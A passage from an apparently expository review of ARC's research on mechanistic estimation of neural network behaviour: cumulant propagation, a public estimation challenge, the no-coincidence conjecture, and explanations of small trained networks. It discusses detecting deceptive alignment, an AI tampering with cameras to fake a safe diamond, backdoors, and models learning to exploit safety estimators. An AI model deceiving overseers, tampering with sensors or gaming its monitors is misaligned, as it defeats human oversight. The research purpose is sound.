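It counts the 100 outputs it has checked and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest. The checked outputs are about 0.098 of the total when $n = 10$ and about $8 \times 10^{-29}$ when $n = 100$.

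If the network always outputs 1, the sampling estimate is right and the mechanistic one is badly wrong. ARC accepts this error because it believes that a network that always outputs 1 has a short explanation of that fact, and the estimator should return 1 only when π contains the explanation. Requiring an explanation is useful against deceptive alignment, where a model's good behaviour on 100 tests might not predict its behaviour elsewhere.

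In his 2026 overview, ARC's Mike Winer says the rule against trusting unexamined behaviour applies to "any object", including pieces of a network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, a mechanistic estimator can't rely on them being correlated in general. Otherwise a designer could hide a sampling procedure inside the analysis of individual layers.

The rule allows mechanistic estimates to use randomness. In Winer's example, each whole number up to $2^{30}$ scores $+1$ if it has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. To estimate the average score, someone could pick $m$ numbers at random and add up their scores. A sampling estimate divides this total by $m$. A mechanistic estimate can presume that the two scores are equally common and unrelated from number to number, so it divides the same total by $2^{30}$. Both estimates use randomly chosen numbers, but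 only the sampling estimate assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones.

ARC says it does not have a formal definition. Its researchers agree well enough in practice for the principle to guide their work, but nobody can completely prove or refute a conjecture when one of its conditions is informal.

ARC tried to find a formal substitute. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, investigated whether a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling. With $N$ random runs, the squared error of sampling is proportional to $1/N$. Adding up the errors for every $N$ gives a multiple of

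$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \cdots,$$

which grows without limit. The conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this cumulative error finite, which corresponds to a logarithmic speed-up. If so, researchers could have searched for estimators with that property, which is purely formal and therefore much easier for AI systems to work with.

An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related conjecture, and the researchers verified it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The main conjecture is therefore very likely false. The property would have been an imperfect substitute anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which run a network on evenly spread inputs instead of random ones, often have it but are not mechanistic.

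The team found mechanistic estimators with the property for several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that solve a random logic puzzle. Hilton and colleagues consider the counterexample only a minor setback for the matching sampling principle, which asks only for estimates as good as sampling. They regard the roughly one person-year that ARC spent on the conjecture as a strategic mistake, because it was predictable that AI systems would soon be able to settle such a problem.

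### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most developed test of the principle concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest common type of neural network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function $\phi$, such as ReLU, to every number in the result:

$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\phi\big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi(W^{(1)}x)\cdots\big).$$

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, used networks with $L$ hidden layers and width $n$, meaning that each hidden layer has $n$ neurons. They drew the weights independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$, a standard way to initialise a network before training. The estimator receives the weights of one such network and has to estimate its average output over standard Gaussian inputs.

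Their method, cumulant propagation, never runs the network on an input. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a probability distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order measure how a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all 0. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some maximum order $K$:

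1. **Start with the inputs.** Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. **Multiply by the weights.** If $Z = WX$, then $\mathrm{Cov}(Z_i, Z_j) = \sum_{a,b} W_{ia}W_{jb}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_a, X_b)$. Third-order cumulants need three weights in each term, fourth-order ones need four, and so on. This step adds no new error.
3. **Apply the activation function.** Write $\phi$ as a series of polynomials, its Hermite expansion, chosen to fit best on a Gaussian with the neuron's estimated mean and variance. A formula then gives the cumulants after the activation from those before it. The algorithm keeps only some of the terms, which introduces an error.
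4. **Repeat for each layer.** At the output, return the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated means.

A network with two inputs is small enough to follow by hand. Let $z_1 = x_1$ and $z_2 = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, and let the output be

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\big).$$

The weights imply that $z_1$ and $z_2$ each have variance 1 and that their covariance is 0.6. After the first ReLU, each has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, and their covariance is 0.180. Their difference has mean 0 and variance

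$$0.341 + 0.341 - 2 \times 0.180 = 0.322.$$

If the difference were Gaussian, applying the last ReLU would give an average of about 0.23. The true average is 0.18. Ignoring the covariance makes the estimate worse, and including a higher-order cumulant improves it:

| Cumulants used for the difference | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Variance, ignoring the covariance | 0.33 |
| Correct variance | 0.23 |
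| Correct variance and fourth-order cumulant | 0.21 |
| True value | 0.18 |

(The third-order cumulant is 0 here because the difference is symmetric.)

The errors are large because the network is narrow. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up hundreds of weakly related numbers, so its distribution is much closer to a Gaussian and the neglected cumulants are smaller. At a fixed depth, the squared error shrinks as $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ grows.

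This rate depends on a detail that the 2022 version of cumulant propagation lacked. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so terms containing high powers of it become negligible as the width grows. A neuron's variance does not shrink with the width, so dropping the corresponding terms in the variance leaves a persistent error. Wu and colleagues therefore treat cumulants in which one neuron appears several times separately, using expansions of $\phi^2$, $\phi^3$ and so on. For odd $K$ they also track one extra number that summarises the cumulants of the next order. When they removed these two adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with the width. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits the new benchmark with leading the team to these details.

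### Results on random networks

For a network of fixed depth, one run takes about $n^2$ operations, so sampling reaches a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$ in time proportional to

$$\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Wu and colleagues proved that the basic version of cumulant propagation matches this. A faster version stores the large tables of third- and higher-order cumulants as products of smaller ones, and takes time proportional to

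$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

It is therefore faster than sampling by a factor of $n$, up to constant factors. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be at most about $1/n^2$. The error bound is an average over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee a good estimate for every network.

The experiments used ReLU networks with widths up to 256. To find the true averages, the researchers ran each network on about 17 billion inputs. With width 256 and four hidden layers, the best versions of cumulant propagation beat sampling at amounts of compute spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. Quasi-Monte Carlo improved on ordinary sampling by only a factor of one to ten.

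The method's advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The researchers conjecture that the error is at most proportional to $(L/n)^K$. If so, a deeper network needs to be wider for the same accuracy. They do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit, or when the width stays fixed and the tolerance shrinks towards 0.

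The comparison also counts arithmetic operations rather than running time. The algorithm's many small operations add little to the count but take up most of the running time, so it is often slower than sampling in practice. Wu and colleagues expect better code to fix this.

For low probability estimation, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of a rare event. They gave cumulant propagation about as many operations as $N = 5{,}695$ runs of sampling. Sampling is worse than always guessing 0 when the probability is below $1/N$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$. But at probabilities 100 times lower, around $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$, the relative error of cumulant propagation was sometimes under 30%. It still beat all the other methods until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower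 than $1/N$.

This is better evidence for mechanistic estimation of rare events than the experiments on language models, where methods that searched for suitable inputs beat extrapolation. The algorithm used only the weights and the input distribution, and it estimated probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling on the same budget. But the event was very simple, since it depended on whether one number in a random network crossed a threshold. The squared error that the principle uses is also a poor way to judge such estimates, because an estimate of 0 for a rare event already has a tiny squared error.

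The estimates are differentiable, so gradient descent can train a network to lower an estimated loss without running it on any examples. Wu and colleagues used this method, which they call mechanistic distillation, to train a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher network of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with a similar number of operations, probably in part because the student's weights were no longer random after the first few steps.

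### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to the public in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. ARC acknowledged that its methods break down as networks get deeper, and said it was confident that others could improve them. It allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best ones to be mechanistic.

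The competition platform AIcrowd gives each entry the weights of random ReLU networks. For each network, the entry has to estimate the average activation of every neuron in the last layer on Gaussian inputs. A grader compares the estimates with averages from a very large random sample. The score for one network is

$$\text{mean squared error} \times \max\left(r,\, \frac{C}{B}\right),$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation the entry used and $B$ is the budget. Lower scores are better. Using less computation improves the score until $C/B$ falls to the floor $r$, which was 0.5 at the launch and 0.1 in the final phase. An entry that exceeds the budget receives the score for estimating 0 everywhere. The networks changed from one stage to the next:

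| Stage | Width | Layers | Budget per network (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 256 | 8 | $3.4 \times 10^{10}$ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ |

ARC's expectation was wrong for Phase 1. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of published entries, describes two entries by a team called Puffi. One is an improved form of cumulant propagation that cut the error of the third-order version by 77%, but its error was still almost eight times that of a quasi-Monte Carlo method on the same networks. Its official score was $1.65 \times 10^{-6}$, about two and a half times worse than that of ordinary sampling. Two other entries scored far better than any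 published technique could explain, and they disappeared from the public leaderboard at the end of the phase.

Some of the successful entries used a fixed set of inputs. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) uses the same input directions for every network, spread very evenly over a sphere. Combined with faster matrix multiplication, this gave a score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. The directions don't depend on the network's weights, so an estimator can beat random sampling without any account of how the network works.

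For Phase 2 the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, which favours cumulant propagation. *Everything we tried*, published by 504aldo in September, describes an entry that was then in about tenth place. The entry tracks third-order cumulants and approximates part of the fourth-order ones from the covariances. Its score was $5.4 \times 10^{-9}$, about 70 times better than ARC's covariance propagation and about 200 times better than sampling on networks of this shape. Some entries scored better, but 504aldo did not know their methods, so the standings did not establish that the best method was mechanistic. Submissions closed on 17 October.

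The contest also shows why it matters that "mechanistic" is undefined. 504aldo's entry doesn't sample inputs, but it uses 16 constants fitted to eight example networks. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, went further and trained part of a Phase 1 estimator end to end. Such constants are useful only if new networks resemble the ones used for fitting, and Winer's rule forbids assuming that unexamined objects behave like examined ones. Fitted constants may be harmless for random networks, which all come from one known distribution, but for a trained network that might be deceptive, they would reintroduce the assumption that mechanistic estimates are supposed to avoid. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the Alignment Research Center says it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants, but it leaves the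 decision to its own discretion.

### Evidence about explanations

The estimator receives no explanation in any of these results. In the terms of the matching sampling principle, the random weights are the context $c$ and $\theta$ is empty, so there is nothing for π to describe. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its estimators for random logic puzzles, matrix permanents and intersections of half-spaces. Success on such problems can't show that trained networks have short explanations, or that an estimator could make good use of one.

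Testing estimators on random networks checks the default assumption behind heuristic explanations, that there is no further structure until someone points some out. A random network has hardly any structure, so an estimator that relies on this assumption should be accurate there. On wide, shallow random networks, it is accurate and beats sampling by a large margin. The principle also covers the case where $\theta$ is empty, so it would be false if mechanistic estimators could not match sampling even on random networks.

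The poor results on 32 layers leave the principle unconfirmed for deep networks, even in the case that should be easiest. They don't refute it, because the principle allows the estimator to be slower than sampling by a constant factor, and a comparison at one width and depth can't distinguish a large constant from a real failure.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and each step of training is an inductive step. Training can make some high-order cumulants important, and an algorithm that keeps only the low-order ones will miss them. π would then have to identify which high-order cumulants to track. A good estimator for random networks would help show when this advice is needed. If a trained network's true average is many standard deviations from the estimate, ARC's no-coincidence principle implies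 that the gap has a structural reason.

ARC has not yet worked out how an estimator should use that reason. In June 2026 Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which someone has to identify structure and pass it to an estimator. He thought a good toy example would be a major success and continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

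## Can suitable explanations be found for trained networks?

A network's behaviour could have an explanation that is too hard to find in practice. ARC is therefore making two bets: that every surprising behaviour of a computation has an explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. Christiano thinks the first is very likely to be right, but gives the second less than even odds.

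### The no-coincidence principle

Mathematicians have long believed, without a proof, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of pi. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the expansion, there ought to be a reason, and nobody has seen any sign of one. This reasoning relies on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which holds that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand why, although as of 2025 the only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

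In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), ARC's Eric Neyman turned the principle into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which always give different outputs for different inputs. Each circuit takes $3n$ bits and returns $3n$ bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros.

Suppose $n = 10$ and the circuit behaves like a random permutation. About a million inputs ($2^{20}$) end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too. We should expect about a thousand matches. The probability of none is

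$$(1 - 2^{-10})^{2^{20}} \approx e^{-1024} \approx 10^{-445}.$$

Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because the final zeros become ones, and this reason is short enough to write down. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has such a reason. More exactly, there is an efficient program $V$ that takes a circuit and a piece of advice π. $V$ accepts every circuit with the property when given some π of reasonable length (polynomial in the size of the circuit), but for 99% of random circuits no π makes it accept.

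$V$ is more lenient than a proof verifier. Consider a circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any pattern. It has only $2^n$ separate chances to produce a match, each with probability $2^{-n}$, so it has the property by chance about 37% of the time. $V$ has to accept every such circuit that has the property, and with nothing to distinguish them, it will also accept some that don't. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. NP = coNP would mean that every unsolvable logic puzzle has a short proof that it is unsolvable.

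The principle allows some oddities to have no reason. Hilton points out that ten bits are enough to specify about a thousand possible coincidences. If each has a 1% chance, about ten should happen for no reason.

There is little direct evidence for the conjecture. Neyman reports that in ARC's experiments, small circuits with the property had very obvious structure that produced it, but small circuits also have little room for less obvious structure. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. A commenter saw no reason to believe the assumption, and the result is not evidence for or against the original conjecture. A sceptic writing in *refuting NCP* expects the principle to hold for "squishy", roughly compressible systems but not in general, though they later decided that their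 attempted counterexamples didn't count.

Matolcsi's most worrying example is the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every multiple of four there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with $+1$s and $-1$s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. Matolcsi remarked that ARC is now more or less committed to the view that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

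ARC suspects that its conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. If the conjecture were false, ARC might lose confidence that networks can be explained and change direction. Even if it were proved, most of the work would remain, because a π of polynomial length could still be far larger than the network, and the conjecture does not provide a way to find it.

### Explaining a network while it trains

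The basic sampling benchmark also requires only that a good π exists. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version, in which an algorithm must produce π. A training algorithm $T$ turns a random seed $s$ into weights $\theta = T(s)$. The seed determines the starting weights and the random choice of training examples. An explaining algorithm $E$ receives the same seed, outputs $\pi = E(s)$, and has to satisfy

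$$\mathrm{Time}(E) \le O(\mathrm{Time}(T)).$$

The estimator then receives $T(s)$ and $E(s)$, and its squared error must match that of sampling on average over seeds as well as contexts.

With the seed, $E$ can follow every step of training and add to π whenever a step adds structure to the weights. If $E$ takes as long as $T$, running both takes twice as much compute as running $T$ alone. ARC calls this an alignment tax of 100% and considers the extra compute small relative to the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

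The history of training can matter even when the weights have no structure to explain. Suppose $T$ generates a million random functions, each depending on ten input bits, and keeps the one that outputs 1 most often. That function will output 1 on nearly 58% of inputs. How it works doesn't explain the excess over 50%, but $E$ can record in π that $T$ picked the highest of a million. The estimator can't check this quickly, so it has to rely on π. ARC accepts that because the benchmark already requires accurate estimates on average. Making π checkable would multiply the estimator's running time by the size of $\theta$, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

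Christiano's 2022 definition of a mechanistic explanation used only the weights and the input distribution. π may now also include facts about how training selected the weights.

ARC also wants to watch training because finished weights may be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is the kind of scrambling that Christiano and colleagues assumed in their proof that some backdoors have no efficient defence. ARC's Mike Winer warns that if someone scrambled a network's weights this way, an efficient observer could learn nothing from them beyond the network's input-output behaviour, so analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC wants to avoid this problem by recording each new piece of structure as training adds it.

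For example, a model might learn that a certain mixture of chemicals makes refrigerators work better but ruins the ozone layer. If humans don't know this, they won't recognise the danger when the model recommends the mixture, and extracting the fact from the finished weights may be infeasible. Winer hopes that whenever the model learns a fact, π gains it too, so that the estimated probability of catastrophe accounts for it.

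Winer suspects that watching a network's training is closely related to finding a short description of the network. AlphaZero, a game-playing network, learned without a training set, so the rules of some board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. Together these form a very short program, but running it means repeating the whole training. Winer tentatively suggests that π could be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last.

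Watching training doesn't help if the model has already been trained. Matolcsi asks what ARC would do if a company were still adapting a base model it had built years earlier, and thinks ARC might have to ask for a new one trained from scratch. $E$ would also have to start during pre-training, when the model is only learning to predict text and nobody knows which behaviours will matter. π therefore has to be general enough to turn into an explanation of any of them later.

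### Evidence from small trained networks

AlgZoo lets us compare these ambitions with what ARC can do by hand. Its networks have 8 to 1,408 weights and perform simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has worked longest on recurrent networks that read a list one number at a time and find the position of the second-largest number.

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Full |
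| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Partial |

With two numbers, the network has to pick the smaller one. Its choice depends on the sign of

$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1,$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive and take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four of the regions, it is enough to check which coefficient is larger to see that the network is always right. The other two contain the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the choice should switch. There $a_0$ and $a_1$ are equal to within about one part in $2^{11}$, so the switch comes very slightly off the line. The network is wrong only in the sliver between, which makes up

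$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

of the plane. This is very close to the measured error rate, and the calculation takes a handful of operations where sampling would take tens of thousands of runs. Under surprise accounting, the checks cost 14 bits for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for the easy regions and 22 for the near-equality in the other two. ARC thinks the total of 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, and so counts this as full understanding.

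Checking regions one at a time soon becomes impossible because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and the resulting method was roughly as efficient as sampling. The researchers also understood the network well enough to build an improved version by hand that was 99.99% accurate.

The 432-weight network has 16 neurons, and ARC has worked out roughly what five of them do. Some compute the largest number so far with one position left out. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 gives 7, while leaving out either of the others gives 9, so we can work out the position of the largest number and the value of the second largest from these maxima. ARC built a network by hand that uses all ten such maxima and is right 99% of the time. But the handmade network has 22 neurons, and ARC can't match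 most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one. The trained network's other 11 neurons have denser connections, and the errors from approximating the first five matter more as the analysis continues. ARC could not use its partial understanding to adequately estimate the trained network's 95.3% accuracy.

ARC has challenged others to match sampling on this network, and would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo models a major breakthrough. In August, Hilton (2026) still called the target surprisingly difficult in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks. He was presumably applying a stricter standard, since people worked out the two successful explanations by hand and ARC needs an algorithm that can find explanations for networks with a trillion weights.

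The closest thing to such an algorithm is for a network with two layers of weights, where the first layer is random and very wide and gradient descent trains the second. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work here, because it drops high-order terms and training can make their sum large. Suppose each of 10,000 hidden neurons makes a tiny high-order contribution to the output. If the second layer's weights are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum is about 100 times the size of one contribution. Training can line up their signs so that the sum is 10,000 times the size of one.

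ARC approximates the network by a polynomial in its inputs and puts the coefficients in π. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the coefficients fit in π, and ARC believes an algorithm can learn them alongside gradient descent. The estimator must then sum an infinite series to get the average output. As of 2025, ARC could do this by brute force when the hidden layer is vastly larger than the input, but had made only partial progress on more realistic sizes. The estimators ARC has released since then are for random networks and random products. So for trained networks, ARC has a promising way to obtain π in one narrow case, but no finished method for using it.

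### Facts with no reason inside the network

At least in AlgZoo, a full explanation is possible in principle, because both the task and the inputs are exactly defined. Matolcsi worries most about the empirical regularities that networks learn from real data. For example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of the 2008 election and the history that led to it, none of which is inside the model. An explanation has to take such facts as given, but if it can also take the model's good behaviour as given, it is useless for safety.

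Matolcsi also doubts that a search for explanations would stop at the right point. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned no theory connecting the two. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would seem better than one that listed them separately. If the search rewards such improvements, it may use its compute to rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never learned. The search could then require arbitrarily more compute than training did, and it might run out of time before it reached the parts that matter for deception.

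In 2025 ARC hoped to avoid this with a scoring rule that gave each part of the explanation the right share of the budget. At the time, it expected to treat even some logical facts as given, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. In a 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, ARC acknowledged that this was worrying, because the same reasoning might allow an explanation to take the model's honesty as given. ARC now aims to explain everything purely computational, so it treats only facts about the data as given. π should capture all the structure the network has learned, and the estimator handles unstructured details by spending more time on them. A very specific question that takes $n$ bits to state may need another $n$ bits of advice.

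ARC's preference for simple facts should keep the model's good behaviour off that list. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, corresponding to a tiny part of a model's weights. To treat good behaviour as a fact about the data, we would have to suppose that the process generating the data draws inputs at random and discards any on which this particular model behaves badly. No reasonable learning method would adopt such a complicated hypothesis.

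This reply works fairly well for the apples and the Moon, since two simple facts can stay separate. But someone still has to decide which facts about the data to learn. ARC's proposal, still untested, is to learn whatever is needed to predict the model's loss, on the grounds that this should include everything the model could have learned from its training.

A preference for simple explanations may also select the wrong kind of fact when other agents are involved. Matolcsi explains the food on a shop's shelves by saying that the staff are competent and that stacking shelves is their job. This is short and usually right, but doesn't specify how the food gets there. Similarly, one could explain the vault by saying that a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, which is equally true whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. ARC can insist on a full computational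 account of the AI's own network, but not of people the AI hires, and the simplest fact available about them may be their goals.

### Sampling the data but not the model

Nobody can deduce from a network's weights how often people will ask it for homework help instead of relationship advice. ARC's Winer therefore proposes to learn about the data from samples, while still analysing the model mechanistically. Winer treats the two differently because gradient descent has heavily optimised the model to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, but nothing has optimised nature to do either.

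This can be more accurate than running the model on the same samples. Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is really 0, and the model outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The model's true average output is 0.00135. If we run the model on 10,000 samples, about 13 or 14 will give a 1, and the typical error in our estimate will be 27%. If we use the samples only to estimate the mean of the inputs, and calculate the rest from the model's structure, the typical error is about 3%.

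The improvement depends on knowing that the inputs are Gaussian. Suppose one input in 100,000 is 10 instead of a Gaussian sample, and the model outputs 1 only for inputs above 6. There is a 90% chance that the 10,000 samples contain no such input. The calculation would then give a probability of about one in a billion, ten thousand times too low, even with a perfect analysis of the model. This is a serious limitation for rare catastrophes, because the inputs that cause them may be missing from the data.

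Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, where an attacker plants examples in the training data. The same exception should cover text written by other AI systems, or web pages the model wrote itself, since training may have selected the AIs that wrote it to look harmless too. Defining the inputs by a second network that generates them doesn't solve the problem. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* argues that somebody still has to train the generator on real data and then explain what it does.

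By June 2026 ARC had spent very little time on real data. But Winer thought that within a few months real data had gone from a problem ARC did not know how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions.

### What odds do insiders give?

Matolcsi put the chance of ARC's ambitious agenda working at roughly 0%, where "working" means producing a principled method that scales and solves a significant part of alignment. Matolcsi was nervous about sounding overconfident, and saw a decent chance that the research would produce some useful but less principled technique. Matolcsi said that colleagues at ARC usually gave the ambitious plans a 10–20% chance.

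In 2026 Christiano put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10%. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations automatically and efficiently for trained models, extend the method to models trained on real-world data, and use the results to answer questions that sampling can't. It would have to do all this before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The deadline is one reason his estimate is much lower than his confidence that explanations exist. Christiano believes success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Allowing for the likely failure and for some smaller ways the work could help, he expects ARC's next few years to reduce that risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for instance from 20% to 19.6%.

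The two estimates are of slightly different things, and neither comes from a calculation. According to Matolcsi, a method that explained only networks trained to find the second-largest number would be impressive, but might not carry over to anything else. A method that explained several networks doing different algorithmic tasks would be a great surprise, and would give Matolcsi hope for realistic models as well.

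## Which formal criteria does each use justify?

ARC most explicitly derives criteria from uses in its work on logic puzzles. An algorithm can make several estimates of the probability that a random assignment solves a puzzle, then combine them by linear regression. This lowers the average squared error but sometimes gives a probability below 0 or above 1, and any correction sacrifices some other desirable property. ARC concludes that the right trade-off depends on what kind of accuracy we want, which depends on the application.

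### Eight criteria compared

MAD, LPE and ELK require different properties of π. The table marks a requirement as "stated" if ARC or its researchers have set it out, and "inferred" if it follows from how the methods work.

| Criterion | MAD | LPE | ELK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable sub-explanations | Required (stated) | Not required (inferred) | Required by the two-sensor method (stated) |
| Accuracy in the tails | Not required (inferred) | Required (stated) | Required for estimating detectable tampering (stated) |
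| Average accuracy | Required on the trusted set (stated) | Not enough (stated) | Not enough, since unfamiliar cases matter (stated) |
| Length | No separate limit (inferred) | At most a constant factor larger than the network (stated) | No separate limit (inferred) |
| Human readability | Not required (stated) | Not required (stated) | Required only of the answer (inferred) |
| Verifiability | Useful (inferred) | Not required (stated) | Useful (inferred) |
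| Cost of finding π | Similar to training (inferred) | Similar to training (stated) | Similar to training (inferred) |
| Robustness to training against the result | Required if the detector's score is a training signal (inferred) | Required if the estimate is a training signal (stated) | Required if the answers select plans (inferred) |

The ε procedure detects an abnormal cause by leaving mechanisms out of π, so it needs an explanation whose mechanisms can be separated. LPE uses only the total. ELK's two-sensor method needs an explanation with even smaller parts than MAD does. It has to keep tampering as a cause of each reading but drop it as a cause of their agreement, so the explanation can't treat tampering as a single item.

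MAD doesn't require an estimate of how likely tampering is. If π omits tampering, no sub-explanation accounts for a diamond that appears safe because of tampering, so the procedure still flags it. Omitting a rare but harmless mechanism causes only an occasional false alarm. Omitting a common one is much worse, because it can leave the procedure with no plausibly good sub-explanations to compare. For example, if π accounts for only 95% of the behaviour on the trusted set and ε is 0.001, no part of π can account for the required 99.9%.

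The matching sampling principle limits the length of π so that π can't list the answer to every question. MAD hardly needs such a limit because a list would fail anyway. If π only listed training cases, the ε procedure could drop any one of them and would flag everything.

A length limit should also count only structure. ARC's Mike Winer gives the example of a random string. No program much shorter than the string can produce it, yet "it's random" describes everything important about it. ARC's current ideas about π draw on a measure called sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which a given string looks typical.

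None of the three uses requires people to understand π, because a program reads it. Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, describes MAD as similar to mechanistic interpretability but without requiring human understanding. ELK has to produce an answer that people understand, such as "the diamond is gone", but they don't need to understand π itself.

An unreadable π is hard to check, but ARC accepts this because its benchmark already requires accurate estimates on average. This argument is good for LPE, which uses only the estimates. It is weaker for MAD and the two-sensor method, which also depend on how π divides the total among mechanisms. Although developers can test an estimate of a common event by running the model, they usually can't look up which mechanism produced an output unless they planted a backdoor themselves.

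All three uses need an algorithm that finds π in roughly the time training takes, because otherwise developers of large models could not obtain π. The uses differ more in how much compute they need to apply π. LPE needs one estimate per model, or one per training step if developers train against the estimate. MAD has to check every input the model receives, so a detector that uses as much compute as the model doubles the compute needed for every answer.

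Matolcsi writes that developers can treat an LPE estimate as a real probability, for example in a safety case (a documented argument that a system is safe), or as a number to push down in training. To count as a real probability, the estimate has to refer to the inputs the model will actually meet. Training can use any distribution on which the estimate is high, but the model may then learn to exploit the estimator's errors. Matolcsi calls this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

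Even choosing among finished models can have this effect. Suppose 1,000 models all have a catastrophe probability of $10^{-6}$, and the base-10 logarithms of their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1, so that estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates will typically be about $6 \times 10^{-10}$, or 1,700 times too low. Gradient descent selects from far more than 1,000 possibilities.

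ARC's plan therefore needs an "adversarially robust" estimator. The matching sampling principle doesn't quite provide one. Its "train and explain" version takes a training algorithm $T$ as given and requires an explaining algorithm $E$ that can keep up with it. But a $T$ that trains against the estimate needs $E$'s output at every step, so we can't specify $T$ before $E$. MAD has the same problem when developers train on the detector's score. ELK has a similar problem even without training, if operators search thousands of plans for one that gets the answer "the diamond is safe".

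### A rare feature and an average loss

ARC's layer-by-layer method models each layer's activations by minimising the KL divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another on average. ARC points out that a "lethality" feature might help estimate the probability of a catastrophe but be almost useless for modelling typical inputs.

Suppose such a feature is active on one input in a million and causes a catastrophe whenever it is active. Let $p$ be the true probability that it is active and $q$ the probability in the fitted model. When both are small, the error adds about

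$$p\left(\frac{q}{p} - 1 - \ln\frac{q}{p}\right)$$

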